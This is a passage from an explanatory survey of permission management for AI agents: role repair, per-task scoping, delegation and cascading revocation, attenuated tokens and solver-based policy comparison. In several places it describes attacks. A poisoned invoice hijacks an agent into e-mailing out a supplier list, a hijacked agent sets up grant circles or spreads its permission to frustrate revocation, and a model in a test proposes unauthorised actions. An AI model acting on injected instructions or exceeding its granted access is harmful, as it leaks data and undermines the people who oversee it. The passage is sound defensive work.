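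Other repair programs take a list of permissions to add or remove and make exactly those changes to users' access. A setting between 0 and 1 determines whether the program stays close to the old roles or simplifies them. In a test on Domino, a standard role-mining dataset, one such program started with 73 roles and added the same six missing permissions in 715 different orders. Everyone ended up with the same access each time, but with the setting at 0.1, near the end that favours the old roles, the number of roles left ranged from 28 to 43 depending on the order. Incremental updates can therefore leave two departments with identical access but quite different roles, just because their requests arrived in a different order.

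The same tests also roughly show when rebuilding becomes easier. When the target stayed close to the old roles, a planned series of edits took fewer steps than erasing everything and entering it again. Planning no longer had an advantage once the setting passed about 0.65 on a small company example, or 0.35 on Domino. These figures are based on administrators' steps and exclude the time people need to learn new roles.

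### Generating permissions for each task

Role mining can't help with a newly deployed agent because the agent has no history from which to build a matrix (*PRISM*, 2026). *PRISM* also points out that role mining doesn't establish whether an agent can still finish a task after losing permissions. Other systems derive the required permissions from the task itself.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) limits the permissions of agents that act on a user's accounts in services such as Gmail and Slack. These services use OAuth, a protocol that lets an outside program act on an account without seeing the password. OAuth divides access into scopes, each of which permits certain tool calls. MiniScope arranges these scopes in a hierarchy, where one scope is broader than another if it supports more tools. When a user makes a request, the agent submits a plan. MiniScope then uses integer programming,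 a standard optimisation method, to find the smallest set of permissions that covers the plan, and prompts the user to approve any new ones. It checks every call against the granted permissions and keeps the user's credentials away from the agent.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on artificial requests for ten real applications. When they had language models choose the permissions instead, proprietary models found the smallest set 70–83% of the time and open-source models 20–34%. MiniScope's solver also found six connectors in real use with more permissions than they needed, and it added 1–6% to running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm permissions in 18–60% of cases, depending on their type.

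MiniScope combines regeneration with incremental updating. It works out the permissions each request needs from scratch, but keeps those the user has already granted and adds to them. It guarantees that every executed call falls within the permissions granted at that moment, but an injected instruction can still cause further calls within the same scope. Since the plan comes from the untrusted agent, a manipulated plan may also lead to a request for excessive permissions, in which case the user's judgement is the only protection.

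*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan) proposes granting a company's AI agent a permission only if it passes three separate checks. The first is a fixed list of the permissions each department's agents may ever have. The second is a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, which reads the task description and predicts the permissions the task needs. The third is a set of fixed rules that prohibit dangerous combinations of permissions.

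*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* tests this design on 600 tasks at a fictional company with six departments and 15 permissions. Noyan trained a fairly small language model, RoBERTa-large, on 500 of the tasks and compared it with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on the other 100.

| Result on 100 test tasks | RoBERTa-large | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
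| Tasks given a permission they didn't need | 23% | 42% |
| Tasks denied a permission they needed | 21% | 11% |
| Precision, averaged over permissions | 0.897 | 0.842 |

The ceilings alone removed 27.9% of the exposure created by granting everything, with riskier permissions weighted more heavily. Adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. That is the best evidence here for generating permissions per task, since well-kept roles left most of the exposure in place. But the 84.4% also counts permissions the classifier wrongly removed. Noyan's standard for deployment, set before the experiments, required precision of at least 0.90 and allowed fewer than 10% of tasks to lack a needed permission. Neither model met it at any of the six settings tested.

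The prohibitions added no measurable protection on top of the classifier. With the classifier bypassed, they cut the ceilings of three departments by 11.5–13.6% but blocked 6–31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. They also cover only the permissions granted for a single task. If an agent may read the supplier list in a morning task and send e-mail in an afternoon task, it never holds the forbidden pair of permissions at once, but it can still e-mail out whatever it kept from the morning.

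An attacker who controls the task description can make the classifier grant too many permissions, but never more than the ceiling allows, because each generated set can only narrow a policy that people have reviewed.

### When several grants are equally small

All these methods look for the least access that a task requires, but there may be more than one answer. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, tested whether this happens in the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. Let T be the set of operations in a task and A(F) the set of operations that a grant F allows. F is sufficient if T ⊆ A(F). A sufficient grant F is minimal if no other sufficient grant allows only a proper subset of A(F). Two minimal grants can each allow an operation that the other doesn't.

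This happened in 29.8–33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business services, and in 3.2% of tasks built from Google's resources. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the rates for real agents may differ. One task was to read the description of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. It has two minimal grants. One allows 286 operations, some of which change data, in 10 services. The other is read-only but allows 565 operations in 27 services. Which is safer depends on whether the company worries more about damage or leaks.

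Regenerating a policy can therefore expand an agent's access unpredictably, even when its task hasn't changed. If the program picks one minimal grant this month and a different one next month, the agent gains at least one operation it didn't have before. That counts as an expansion, although both policies are as small as possible. Microsoft's own risk levels often fail to flag the difference. For example, two minimal grants for the same task have the same rating, although the first reaches 355 endpoints (addresses for particular operations) and the second reaches 11.

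Letting a model choose the grant helps only partly. Six leading models, choosing from lists that mixed minimal and larger grants, picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. A program could also avoid needless switches by keeping the current grant whenever it is still minimal.

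### Withdrawing only what depends on a change

Sometimes a change affects only some of a user's approvals. Suppose a user asks an agent to book flights for two passengers, A and B, and then moves B's trip to Saturday. Asking for every approval again would be tedious, but keeping them all might let the agent book on terms the user never saw. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tracks which approvals depend on which instructions, so the system can withdraw only those affected.

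Their graph has three kinds of node: what the user has authorised, facts from trusted sources such as a current fare, and values derived from these, such as the amount to pay. An arrow runs from each node to those that depend on it. Every node has a version number, and a derived node records which versions it used. If Δ is the set of nodes that an update changes directly, the set of nodes to recompute is

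I = Δ ∪ {every node reachable from Δ along the arrows}.

When B's date changes, the system recomputes B's flight and price and leaves A's booking approved. If the new fare is $120 and the user's limit is $100, the system asks the user to raise B's limit and asks nothing about A. When several things are missing, it requests only those that it can't derive from the others. Wang and colleagues call this minimal repair. A user can change their own limits this way but can't waive a business rule, such as an airline's refund conditions.

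Wang and colleagues prove that an action keeps its approval if nothing it depends on has changed and its permitted number of uses is unaffected. This is workflow preservation for individual actions, but the proof assumes that developers have declared every dependency. If they forget to declare that a refund depends on the payment method, the refund can wrongly stay approved after the payment method changes.

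The evaluation used 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. It compared the system with other methods, including three existing safeguards and an agent with only written instructions. Of the safeguards, AgentSpec and ToolGuard check calls against fixed rules, while Progent generates and updates a policy for each task. The table gives the percentage of tasks each method completed without an unsafe change to the database.

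| Tasks and model | Instructions only | AgentSpec | ToolGuard | Progent | Authorization Closure Graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.0 | 70.0 | 64.0 | 68.0 | 80.0 |
| Airline, GPT-5.6-Terra | 50.0 | 42.0 | 46.0 | 48.0 | 64.0 |
| Airline, Gemini-3.6-Flash | 50.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 48.0 | 72.0 |
| Retail, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.8 | 86.0 | 69.3 | 62.3 | 85.1 |
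| Retail, GPT-5.6-Terra | 59.6 | 64.9 | 49.1 | 48.2 | 69.3 |
| Retail, Gemini-3.6-Flash | 78.1 | 80.7 | 66.7 | 54.4 | 82.5 |

Across all 492 runs, 8 tasks were left with an unsafe change with the graph, compared with 75 with instructions alone and between 41 and 45 with each of the other safeguards.

In a further test on the airline tasks, 21 of 150 runs included an unsafe action when the system started over after a change, discarding all approvals, compared with 6 when it discarded only the affected ones. This is odd, because withdrawing more approvals shouldn't make an agent less safe. Each task ran only once per model, with a simulated user, so chance or differences between the conversations may explain part of the gap.

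ClosureBench, a second test by Wang and colleagues, removes that uncertainty by using fixed rules and no language model. It has 936 cases, built from 13 recorded tool calls with artificial dependencies added. Each method can get answers about a limited number of missing items before it must decide.

| Treatment of earlier approvals | Safe success with 4 answers | Safe success with 16 answers | Unsafe cases with 4 answers |
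| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep all, without checking versions | 25.0% | 25.0% | 702 |
| Discard all after any change | 37.5% | 79.2% | 0 |
| Discard the affected ones, request every missing item | 69.4% | 91.7% | 0 |
| Discard the affected ones, request the minimal set | 91.7% | 100.0% | 0 |

In this test, a complete reset is perfectly safe, but it uses up the user's answers on renewing approvals that were still valid. Patching without a record of dependencies is dangerous. Careful patching lets legitimate work continue with fewer questions, which matters because people who face too many prompts tend to stop reading them.

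### Combining repair with regeneration

A company can treat a generated policy as a proposal and review each difference from the current policy before installing it. Each added permission needs a reason, and before removing one the company should check whether the agent needs it for rare work such as the year-end accounts. Noyan used generated tasks to find such gaps. Comparing these tasks with the written policy initially found 46 violations of the department ceilings, and revising the tasks and the policy together reduced these to three. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that evaluations of least-privilege systems should count wrongful denials and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. The same measures would suit a trial run of a new policy.

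Constraints are easier to carry over if they refer to permissions rather than roles. A rule such as "nobody may hold both 'prepare payments' and 'approve payments'" still works however a program arranges the roles, as long as the permissions keep their meaning. Some information, such as who granted a permission to whom, can't be recovered from the matrix. The company will need to know this if it later has to revoke the grant.

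A rebuilt policy may also allow past attacks if the system learns its rules from earlier runs, as AgentGuardian does, because some of those runs may include attacks that succeeded. If a poisoned invoice led the accounts agent to e-mail the supplier list to an outside address in March, the logs contain that call among thousands of ordinary ones, and a policy generated in April may allow it. Someone has to remove suspicious runs from the logs first, which is possible only for attacks that the company has discovered. An incremental update doesn't learn from the logs, but it also won't close the gap that let the call through.

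Neither method alone handles unfinished work, such as payments still awaiting approval. The rebuild must preserve the record of who prepared each payment and keep the same agent identifiers.

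## Revoking permissions that agents have passed on

An agent that hands part of its work to another agent often has to pass on a permission too. If the company later revokes the first agent's permission, it has to decide whether the second agent may keep it. The company can't decide this from a list of who currently holds which permission, the kind a role miner uses, because the list doesn't show where each permission came from.

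### Delegation as a graph

Researchers draw delegation as a graph, usually one for each permission. The root is the source of authority, such as the owner of the data. An arrow runs from whoever grants the permission to whoever receives it. Some grants include the right to pass the permission on, while others cover only its use. In *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2014), someone can pass a permission on only if an unbroken chain of grants that include this right connects them to the root.

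Suppose the finance manager owns a folder of supplier contracts, and the department's agents have shared the permission to read it:

| From | To | May the recipient pass it on? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manager | Accounts agent | yes |
| Manager | Enquiry agent | yes |
| Enquiry agent | Accounts agent | no |
| Accounts agent | Expenses agent | no |

The enquiry agent's grant to the accounts agent looks redundant. The enquiry agent made it when asking the accounts agent to check a contract, by attaching the permission to the request. The manager now revokes the accounts agent's permission. The accounts agent still holds the enquiry agent's grant, but it no longer has the right to pass the permission on, so its grant to the expenses agent has no support.

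### Cascading revocation

In *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, Griffiths and Wade (1976) worked out cascading revocation for System R, an IBM research database whose users could share tables without going through an administrator. They defined revoking a grant as returning to the state that would exist if the grant had never been made. Revocation therefore also removes any grants that depended on it, and any that depended on those.

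The database has to trace each chain of grants back to the owner, because grants can run in a circle. If X grants a permission to Y and Y grants it back to X, each still holds a grant from the other after the owner revokes X's original grant, so checking whether each user still holds some other grant is not enough. A hijacked agent could set up such a circle with a helper in seconds, well before an administrator noticed.

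System R avoids tracing every chain of grants by storing the time of each grant. In Griffiths and Wade's example, at time 20 B grants X the right to delete rows. X grants this right to Y at time 25, and C also grants it to X at time 30. When B then revokes its grant, X keeps the right because of C's grant, but Y loses it because, without B's grant, X didn't have the right at time 25. Y keeps the right to read, which X had already received from A at time 15.

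If A revokes a permission that A gave X to pass on to Y, Y keeps it if B had also given it to X before X passed it on. A may not expect this, because A can't see B's grant. Griffiths and Wade therefore proposed labelled grants. When A revokes a labelled grant, this also revokes X's grants with the same label, even if X still holds the permission from someone else.

Cascading revocation can also remove too much. Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997), in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, describe an employee who is promoted and no longer needs an old permission. A cascade would delete every grant the employee had made under it, and someone would have to reissue them all. They added a noncascading revocation, which withdraws the single grant but keeps the grants the recipient has made to others.

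### Eight kinds of revocation

*Revocations* (Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues, 2001) classifies revocations by three choices, which give eight combinations. A revocation can be local, affecting only the recipient, or global, also affecting those whose permissions depended on the recipient. It can be weak, leaving other people's grants to the recipient in place, or strong, also removing any such grants from people whose own permissions depend on the revoker. Finally, it can delete grants or only block them.

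Under the rules as Cramer and colleagues restate them, the four ways of deleting the manager's grant to the accounts agent all have different results:

| Revocation | Can the accounts agent still read the folder? | Can the expenses agent? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak, local | yes | yes |
| Weak, global | yes | no |
| Strong, local | no | yes |
| Strong, global | no | no |

The enquiry agent keeps its access in every case. The strong forms remove its grant to the accounts agent because the enquiry agent's own authority comes from the manager. The local forms replace the accounts agent's grant to the expenses agent with one directly from the manager. The expenses agent can keep working, but the manager becomes the source of a permission they may never have considered.

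The right choice depends on the reason for revoking. If the accounts agent is only changing duties, the expenses agent should probably keep its access. If a poisoned invoice has hijacked the accounts agent, the manager can't trust any grant it made and should choose the strong global form. An interface that offers only a "revoke" button doesn't let the manager make this choice.

Blocking suits an investigation because the administrator can lift the block later and restore the earlier state. Models differ in which grants a block covers. In Bertino and colleagues' model, a negative authorisation overrides every grant the user holds, whereas in Cramer and colleagues' version it blocks only grants from the same grantor. Under that version, if the manager placed a weak block on the accounts agent, the agent could still read the folder through the enquiry agent's grant.

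What an agent does just before a revocation can change the result. In *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, Cramer and Casini describe a user A who has granted a permission to both B and C. A is about to apply a strong global deletion to B, and B is about to grant the same permission to C. C is unaffected if A acts first, but if B acts first, C loses its access too under Hagström and colleagues' definitions, including what it had received directly from A. Cramer and Casini treat this as a flaw and propose definitions that avoid it. A hijacked agent could exploit this effect by granting its permission to every agent it can reach, so that all of them lose access when the manager tries to remove the hijacked agent.

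### When several agents share another one

Many agent systems have specialists that several other agents use. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, ask which agents should lose a permission when somebody withdraws one grant in such a system. Let G be the graph of grants, e the withdrawn grant and reach(G) the set of agents that some chain connects to a root. The agents that should lose the permission are

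T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}),

where the backslash means "without". These are the agents for which every chain from a root runs through e. If an agent has a chain that avoids e, that chain survives. If all its chains use e, none does. A program needs only two searches of the graph to find the set, which took about 2 milliseconds for 2,000 agents.

Suppose the accounts and enquiry agents each let a shared search agent read the contracts, and the search agent lets a summary agent read them. If the accounts agent withdraws its grant, the search and summary agents should keep their access, because the enquiry agent's grant still stands. A program that treats the graph of grants as a tree would cut off the search agent and everything below it, and the enquiry agent's work would stop. A cascade can also revoke too little. If the search agent passes the permission to another firm's translation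 service, a cascade through the company's own records will miss that service.

Withdrawing several grants at once can cut off agents that no single withdrawal would. If the accounts and enquiry agents both withdraw their grants to the search agent, the search and summary agents lose access, though neither withdrawal alone would cut anyone off. A program that computes the two effects separately from the old graph and then combines them would therefore revoke nothing. Liu and colleagues drew 39,991 sets of two to four grants from random graphs, and this method missed at least one agent in 21.25% of them on average. Updating the graph after each withdrawal avoids the error.

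For a more realistic test, they ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building systems of several agents, and recorded which agent passed which permission to which. They computed the effect of 1,960 withdrawals. Removing the whole subtree gave the right answer for only 35.7% of them, and staying within one organisation's records did so for 49.0%. In the 320 withdrawals where a shared agent had another valid grant, the formula always preserved the agent's access, while subtree revocation always removed it.

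That last result follows from the definitions, since Liu and colleagues selected those 320 cases for having another grant. The cases also cover only about 16 distinct situations, each repeated 20 times. The experiment confirms that the software computes the formula correctly on graphs from real agent software, but it doesn't measure how often companies would have the problem. For some evidence on that, Liu and colleagues extracted 47 graphs from the code of 28 independent LangGraph applications, and 31 of the graphs contained a component with more than one incoming arrow. Sharing therefore seems common, although an arrow in this code shows that one component hands control to another, which may not involve passing on a permission.

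The traces also don't show how agents react to losing a permission while they are working, such as by looking for another route, because Liu and colleagues replayed recorded grants. They did not study how quickly notice of a revocation spreads either, and *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that even a full cascade may not stop a message that an agent has already sent.

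Under the formula, an agent keeps its access as long as one valid chain remains. This is wrong when two managers must both approve the access, because losing either approval should end it. The formula also doesn't account for the order of grants. In the System R example, Y would keep the right to delete rows, because C's later grant still connects X to the owner.

An outside firm may have to act on a revocation without seeing the company's whole graph. VERA sends it a surviving chain for each agent that keeps the permission, and a complete signed list of incoming grants for each agent that loses it. The list stops a sender from making a live agent look disconnected by hiding a grant. In the LangGraph replay, the checker rejected all 260 attempts at this. The method still depends on each organisation signing honest lists.

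### Tokens that can only become narrower

The graph records who may use a permission, but each service also needs a way to check this when an agent calls. Many systems give the agent a token for this purpose. The holder of an attenuated token can make a weaker copy for someone else, but never a stronger one.

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, built such tokens from HMACs, which are short codes that nobody can compute without a secret key. The service that owns the data keeps a key K and issues a token with a random identifier. Each restriction produces a new code, with the old code as the key:

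- s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "records 100 to 500")
- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "read only")

The final token contains the identifier, both restrictions and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. Its holder can add a third restriction by using s₂ as the key. The holder would need s₁ to remove "read only", but can't compute it from s₂. The service recomputes the chain from K and rejects the token if the final code doesn't match. *CAPMAS* (2026) uses these tokens for agents because each agent can narrow its permission before passing it on, without contacting the original issuer.

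*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) requires a child token to name the same action and resource as its parent. The child can't permit more calls or expire later than its parent, and it must allow fewer further handovers, so chains can't grow without limit. It is an inductive invariant that no token allows more than the one at the root, because every permitted derivation preserves this property. An injected instruction, however persuasive, can't make an agent pass on more than it holds.

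In OAuth, by contrast, only the authorisation server can narrow a token's scope, according to *AIP* (2026). *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a format that would let holders narrow tokens themselves, with public-key signatures that any service can check offline. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, so it may still change. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) keeps a central broker, which issues a narrower, short-lived token at each step and ties it to the receiving agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds broad agreement that permissions should narrow at each step, but only among a small number of early proposals.

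Narrowing limits what an agent can pass on but doesn't withdraw permissions. A service that checks tokens offline can't detect a revocation that hasn't reached it. Birgisson and colleagues list the usual remedies, such as making tokens expire within seconds or requiring fresh proof that they are still valid. AgentCap's gateway checks every token in the chain for revocation before each call, so revoking one disables all those derived from it.

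Each of these tokens has a single parent, so revoking one works like revoking one of Griffiths and Wade's labelled grants. If the search agent holds one token from the accounts agent and another from the enquiry agent, the second still works after the company revokes the first. But the search agent has to present the second token, and the summary agent loses access if its own token came from the first.

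### Same access now, different answers later

In one company, a manager lets the accounts agent read the contracts, and the accounts agent lets the enquiry agent read them. In a second company, the manager and the accounts agent do the same, but the manager also gives the enquiry agent permission directly. Both agents can read the contracts in both companies. If the manager then revokes the accounts agent's permission, the enquiry agent should lose access in the first company and keep it in the second.

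Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, show how much information about past grants such cases require. Two grant histories can share one record only if every future series of grants, revocations and uses is valid after both or after neither. Formally, if h is a history and z a possible continuation, the record must determine the set

ρ(h) = { z : every step of h followed by z is valid }.

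Choi and colleagues prove that even a complete table of who can reach whom through chains of grants doesn't determine this set. Their proof takes a root v₀ and N agents in a chain, v₀ → v₁ → … → v_N, and adds any selection of shortcuts, which are direct grants that skip at least one member of the chain. A shortcut never changes who can reach whom, because the chain already connects its two ends.

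With three agents, the chain might run from the manager to the accounts agent, then to the enquiry agent, and then to the expenses agent. Three shortcuts are possible: manager to enquiry, manager to expenses, and accounts to expenses. Each may be present or absent, which gives 2³ = 8 graphs with identical current access. Any two of these graphs differ in at least one shortcut, which a suitable series of revocations reveals. For example, revoking any grants to the expenses agent from the manager and the enquiry agent tests whether the accounts agent also granted it access. If so, the expenses agent can still read the folder; otherwise, it can't. Each of the eight graphs therefore needs a different record.

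In general, N agents give N(N − 1)/2 possible shortcuts and 2^(N(N − 1)/2) possible graphs, all with the same current access. Ten agents give 45 shortcuts and about 35 trillion graphs, but a record needs only 45 bits to distinguish them, one for each shortcut.

The memory required for one permission, counting every possible graph and not just these chains, depends on whether anyone can revoke:

| Rules | Bits for N agents | Bits for 10 agents |
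| --- | --- | --- |
| Grants only | about N | about 10 |
| Grants and revocations | about N² | about 100 |

A system that allows revocation must record extra grants to agents that already have a permission, because one of these may later be the only grant left. Without revocation, a list of current holders is enough. Cascading revocation barely reduces the storage needed. Storage grows with the number of agents, but 10,000 agents would need only about 12.5 megabytes per permission, which a database can easily hold.

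A company can reduce the requirement by limiting how many grantors each agent may have. If each agent has only one, the requirement grows only in proportion to N log N. But the shared search agent could then get its access from either the accounts agent or the enquiry agent, not both, and would lose that access if its grantor lost its own.

These bounds assume that permissions don't affect one another and that anyone who holds a permission may also grant it. Neither is true of real policies, so the amount of memory needed could be different. But the two-company example shows that the basic problem doesn't depend on these assumptions.

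### Regenerating a policy without its history

A program that regenerates a policy from a snapshot of current access has to infer where each permission came from. It might record all of them as direct grants from the manager. Everyone's access stays the same at first, but if the manager later revokes the accounts agent's permission, agents whose permissions depended on it will keep theirs. If the program records a single chain of grants, the same revocation may remove access from agents that also had an independent grant. No program can infer the source correctly every time, because different histories of grants can produce the same snapshot.

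Choi and colleagues also calculate a minimum error rate for partial records. Suppose each shortcut was as likely to exist as not, and a later question is about one chosen at random. A record that keeps half the information about the shortcuts leads to a wrong answer at least 11% of the time. A snapshot of current access keeps none of that information, so answers based on it are no more accurate than a coin toss.

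A program that starts from the full grant history can preserve the correct results of later revocations without copying every entry, as long as it keeps the information that the company's revocation rules use. Under Choi and colleagues' rules, the current graph of grants is enough. System R also needs the times of the grants, and labelled grants need their labels. A company that has lost this information can still review every permission and have the manager grant each one again. Later revocations then have a clear meaning, but these are new decisions and may not match what the earlier grantors intended.

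The program must also keep the rule for restoring access. Suppose the manager revokes the accounts agent's permission and returns it a month later. The expenses agent regains access automatically if the system kept the accounts agent's old grants in a dormant state, but not if a cascade deleted them. With dormant grants, an administrator who thinks they are restoring one agent's permission may restore several.

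### Leaving the grant history to a language model

An agent could try to keep track of grants in its own notes. Choi and colleagues tested this with pairs of invented cases. The two cases in each pair had the same current permissions, later revocation and final question, but opposite correct answers. A model scored only if it answered both correctly.

Four models with downloadable weights first received an extract of past events, limited to 256 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word). Three of them got none of 16 pairs right, and the fourth got two. When the models also received the correct current decision from a trusted source, they scored 15 or 16 out of 16. When a sham lookup instead returned an answer unrelated to the grants, every model scored zero.

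The low scores don't show that the models reasoned badly. In a separate test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the two cases in each pair had identical extracts, so no model could have told the cases apart. GPT-5.6 scored 0 of 32 with the extracts and 30 of 32 with the full history. The high scores with a supplied decision show only that models can follow a correct answer when given one.

A further test separated the task of keeping the record of grants from the task of using it. Two of the models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, read events in batches and updated a memory of up to 1,024 tokens, which was always enough to hold an exact record.

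| Information given to the model | Qwen3.6, pairs correct out of 96 | Gemma 4, pairs correct out of 96 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact record of grants | 94 | 88 |
| Full history | 90 | 86 |
| The model's own memory | 57 | 61 |

Both models did much worse with their own memories, and for different reasons. In the cases with cascades, Gemma's notes sometimes kept a grant but dropped the one it depended on. In the cases with expiry dates, its notes passed a set of fixed checks for 30 of 32 pairs, but it answered only 15 of those 30 correctly. Stronger models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but a company gains little by relying on them because an ordinary program can update the record exactly.

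Choi and colleagues also compared two ways of handling Qwen's decisions, with 128 cases for each. Qwen proposed eight unauthorised actions in each run. All eight took effect when the system followed Qwen's decisions, but none did when a check outside the model compared each proposal with a trusted record of grants.

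## Checking whether a new policy allows more than the old one

An administrator who edits a long policy can grant access by accident, because the effect of one rule depends on all the others. A program can catch such mistakes by comparing the entire old policy with the entire new one. It searches for a call that the new policy allows and the old one forbids. If such a call exists, the update is an expansion.

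### Writing policies as formulas

The program first turns each policy into a logical formula about a call's tool and arguments. The formula is true for exactly the calls that the policy allows. Suppose the accounts agent may prepare payments below $1,000 to any supplier, and the company wants to raise the limit to $5,000 but only for suppliers on an approved list. For the "prepare payment" tool, the formulas are:

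- old: amount < 1,000
- new: amount < 5,000 and supplier ∈ Approved

The program then looks for values that make "new and not old" true. There are too many possible payments to try one by one, so it uses an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which can check ranges of numbers and patterns of text at once. The solver either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. Here it might return a payment of $1,000 to an approved supplier, which would make the update an expansion.

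Cloud companies used this method before anyone applied it to agents. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe Zelkova, a tool that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs many millions of times a day. An AWS policy consists of "allow" and "deny" statements, and a request needs at least one matching "allow" and no matching "deny". If A₁, A₂, … are the formulas for the "allow" statements and D₁, D₂, … those for the "deny" statements, the whole policy is

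(A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ …).

In one example, policy X lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. Zelkova proves that Y allows everything X does. X doesn't allow everything Y does, since Y also lets students read the class roster. Y also lets strangers read the answers, because its "deny" statement applies only to students.

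The wildcards in AWS policies make the comparison PSPACE-complete, but Zelkova solved 99% of queries about real policies in under 160 milliseconds. Policies in other languages may be harder to check. *When Answering Is Administering* proves that checking exactly whether a rule can be deleted safely is coNP-hard in a language whose patterns mix different kinds of wildcard.

AWS customers can check for themselves whether an updated policy allows any new access, using a command listed in AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks*. A policy can also be compared with something other than its previous version. AWS explains that Zelkova finds storage open to the public by comparing a customer's policy with a special one that lets anonymous users in.

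AWS later designed a policy language, Cedar, with this analysis in mind. According to *Cedar* (2024), no earlier authorisation language had a translation into solver formulas that was sound, complete and always decidable. *AutoCedar* (2026) uses a language model to write Cedar policies. It checks each draft with the comparison, which returns a specific request as a counterexample if the draft fails. For commercial agents, AWS has announced a gateway that checks tool calls against Cedar policies (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

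Adding a condition to a policy can make it allow more, as an example in AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* shows. An agent may give a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes a limited-edition product. An administrator then limits that exception to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the longer rule looks stricter. Cedar's analysis reports the new discount rule as "more permissive" and an unchanged refund rule as "equivalent".

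### How Progent checks updates while an agent works

Progent, one of the safeguards that Wang and colleagues tested on customer-service tasks, runs this comparison during the task itself. Each of its rules has the form

E t when { e₁, …, eₙ }, fallback f.

E is "allow" or "forbid", and t is the name of a tool. The rule applies if all the conditions e₁ to eₙ hold for the call's arguments. A condition can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list or match text against a pattern. The fallback f determines what happens if the rule blocks a call. Progent can stop the agent, ask the user, or return a message that explains the refusal and suggests trying other tools or arguments.

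When an agent calls a tool, Progent checks the "forbid" rules for that tool first and blocks the call if one applies. Otherwise, it allows the call if an "allow" rule applies. If no rule applies, it blocks the call, so an agent can't use a tool that the policy doesn't mention.

Let P(c) be what Progent runs when the agent makes call c under policy P. This is c itself if the policy allows it and the fallback if not. The set of allowed calls is then

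A(P) = { c : P(c) = c }.

Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing of P if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning it allows no call that P doesn't. Otherwise it is an expansion. A rewrite that leaves the allowed calls unchanged therefore counts as a narrowing. Progent's solver checks each tool separately.

The policy changes as follows during a task:

1. A language model writes the initial policy from the user's request and the list of tools. It has not yet seen any outside text.
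2. The agent proposes a call, and Progent runs or blocks it.
3. A model decides whether the call is a reason to update the policy. It sees the call but not the result, so instructions hidden in the result can't influence this decision.
4. If an update seems necessary, a model reads the result and drafts a new policy P′.
5. The solver compares P′ with the current policy P. Progent installs a narrowing immediately and sends an expansion to an approver.

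Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the task ends. If P⁽⁰⁾ is the policy after the latest approval and P⁽¹⁾, P⁽²⁾, … are the policies that Progent installs without asking, then

A(P⁽⁰⁾) ⊇ A(P⁽¹⁾) ⊇ A(P⁽²⁾) ⊇ …

Progent's developers call this monotonic confinement. Every automatic update preserves the property that each allowed call was already allowed at the last approval, which makes the property an inductive invariant. A poisoned invoice may cause the model in step 4 to draft a dangerous policy, but the solver compares only the two policies and does not take the invoice as input.

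The developers illustrate the loop with an agent that uses e-mail and Slack and goes through five policies:

| Update | What changes | Result of the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P₁ to P₂ | The agent gains new tools | Expansion, needs approval |
| P₂ to P₃ | The agent may send Slack messages only to Alice | Narrowing, automatic |
| P₃ to P₄ | Same allowed calls | Narrowing, automatic |
| P₄ to P₅ | Same allowed calls | Narrowing, automatic |

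At the fourth step, the agent tries to send an e-mail. Progent blocks the call and returns a message reminding the agent of the user's task, and the agent completes that task at the fifth step. If the policy model had proposed allowing the e-mail, the solver would have classified the update as an expansion, and the approver would have had to decide whether to accept it.

### Policies that only partly overlap

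The payment rule above raises the limit for approved suppliers but stops small payments to everyone else, so the old and new policies each allow some payments that the other blocks. Under Progent's definition, any update that allows a new call is an expansion, however many old calls it removes, so this update counts as one.

This is a cautious choice, but it can delay useful restrictions. If the approver refuses the update, the agent may go on paying unapproved suppliers. A company could avoid this by immediately installing a policy that allows only the calls in both A(P) and A(P′), and holding the rest of the update for approval. Until the rest is approved, the agent could make only payments under $1,000 to approved suppliers. The intersection is always a narrowing, but it may interrupt work that needs both the old permissions and the new ones.

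The approver also needs more than one example. A $1,000 payment that only the new policy allows shows that the policy is broader, but not that the limit has risen fivefold. A useful display would describe the whole difference between the policies.

### Experiments with Progent

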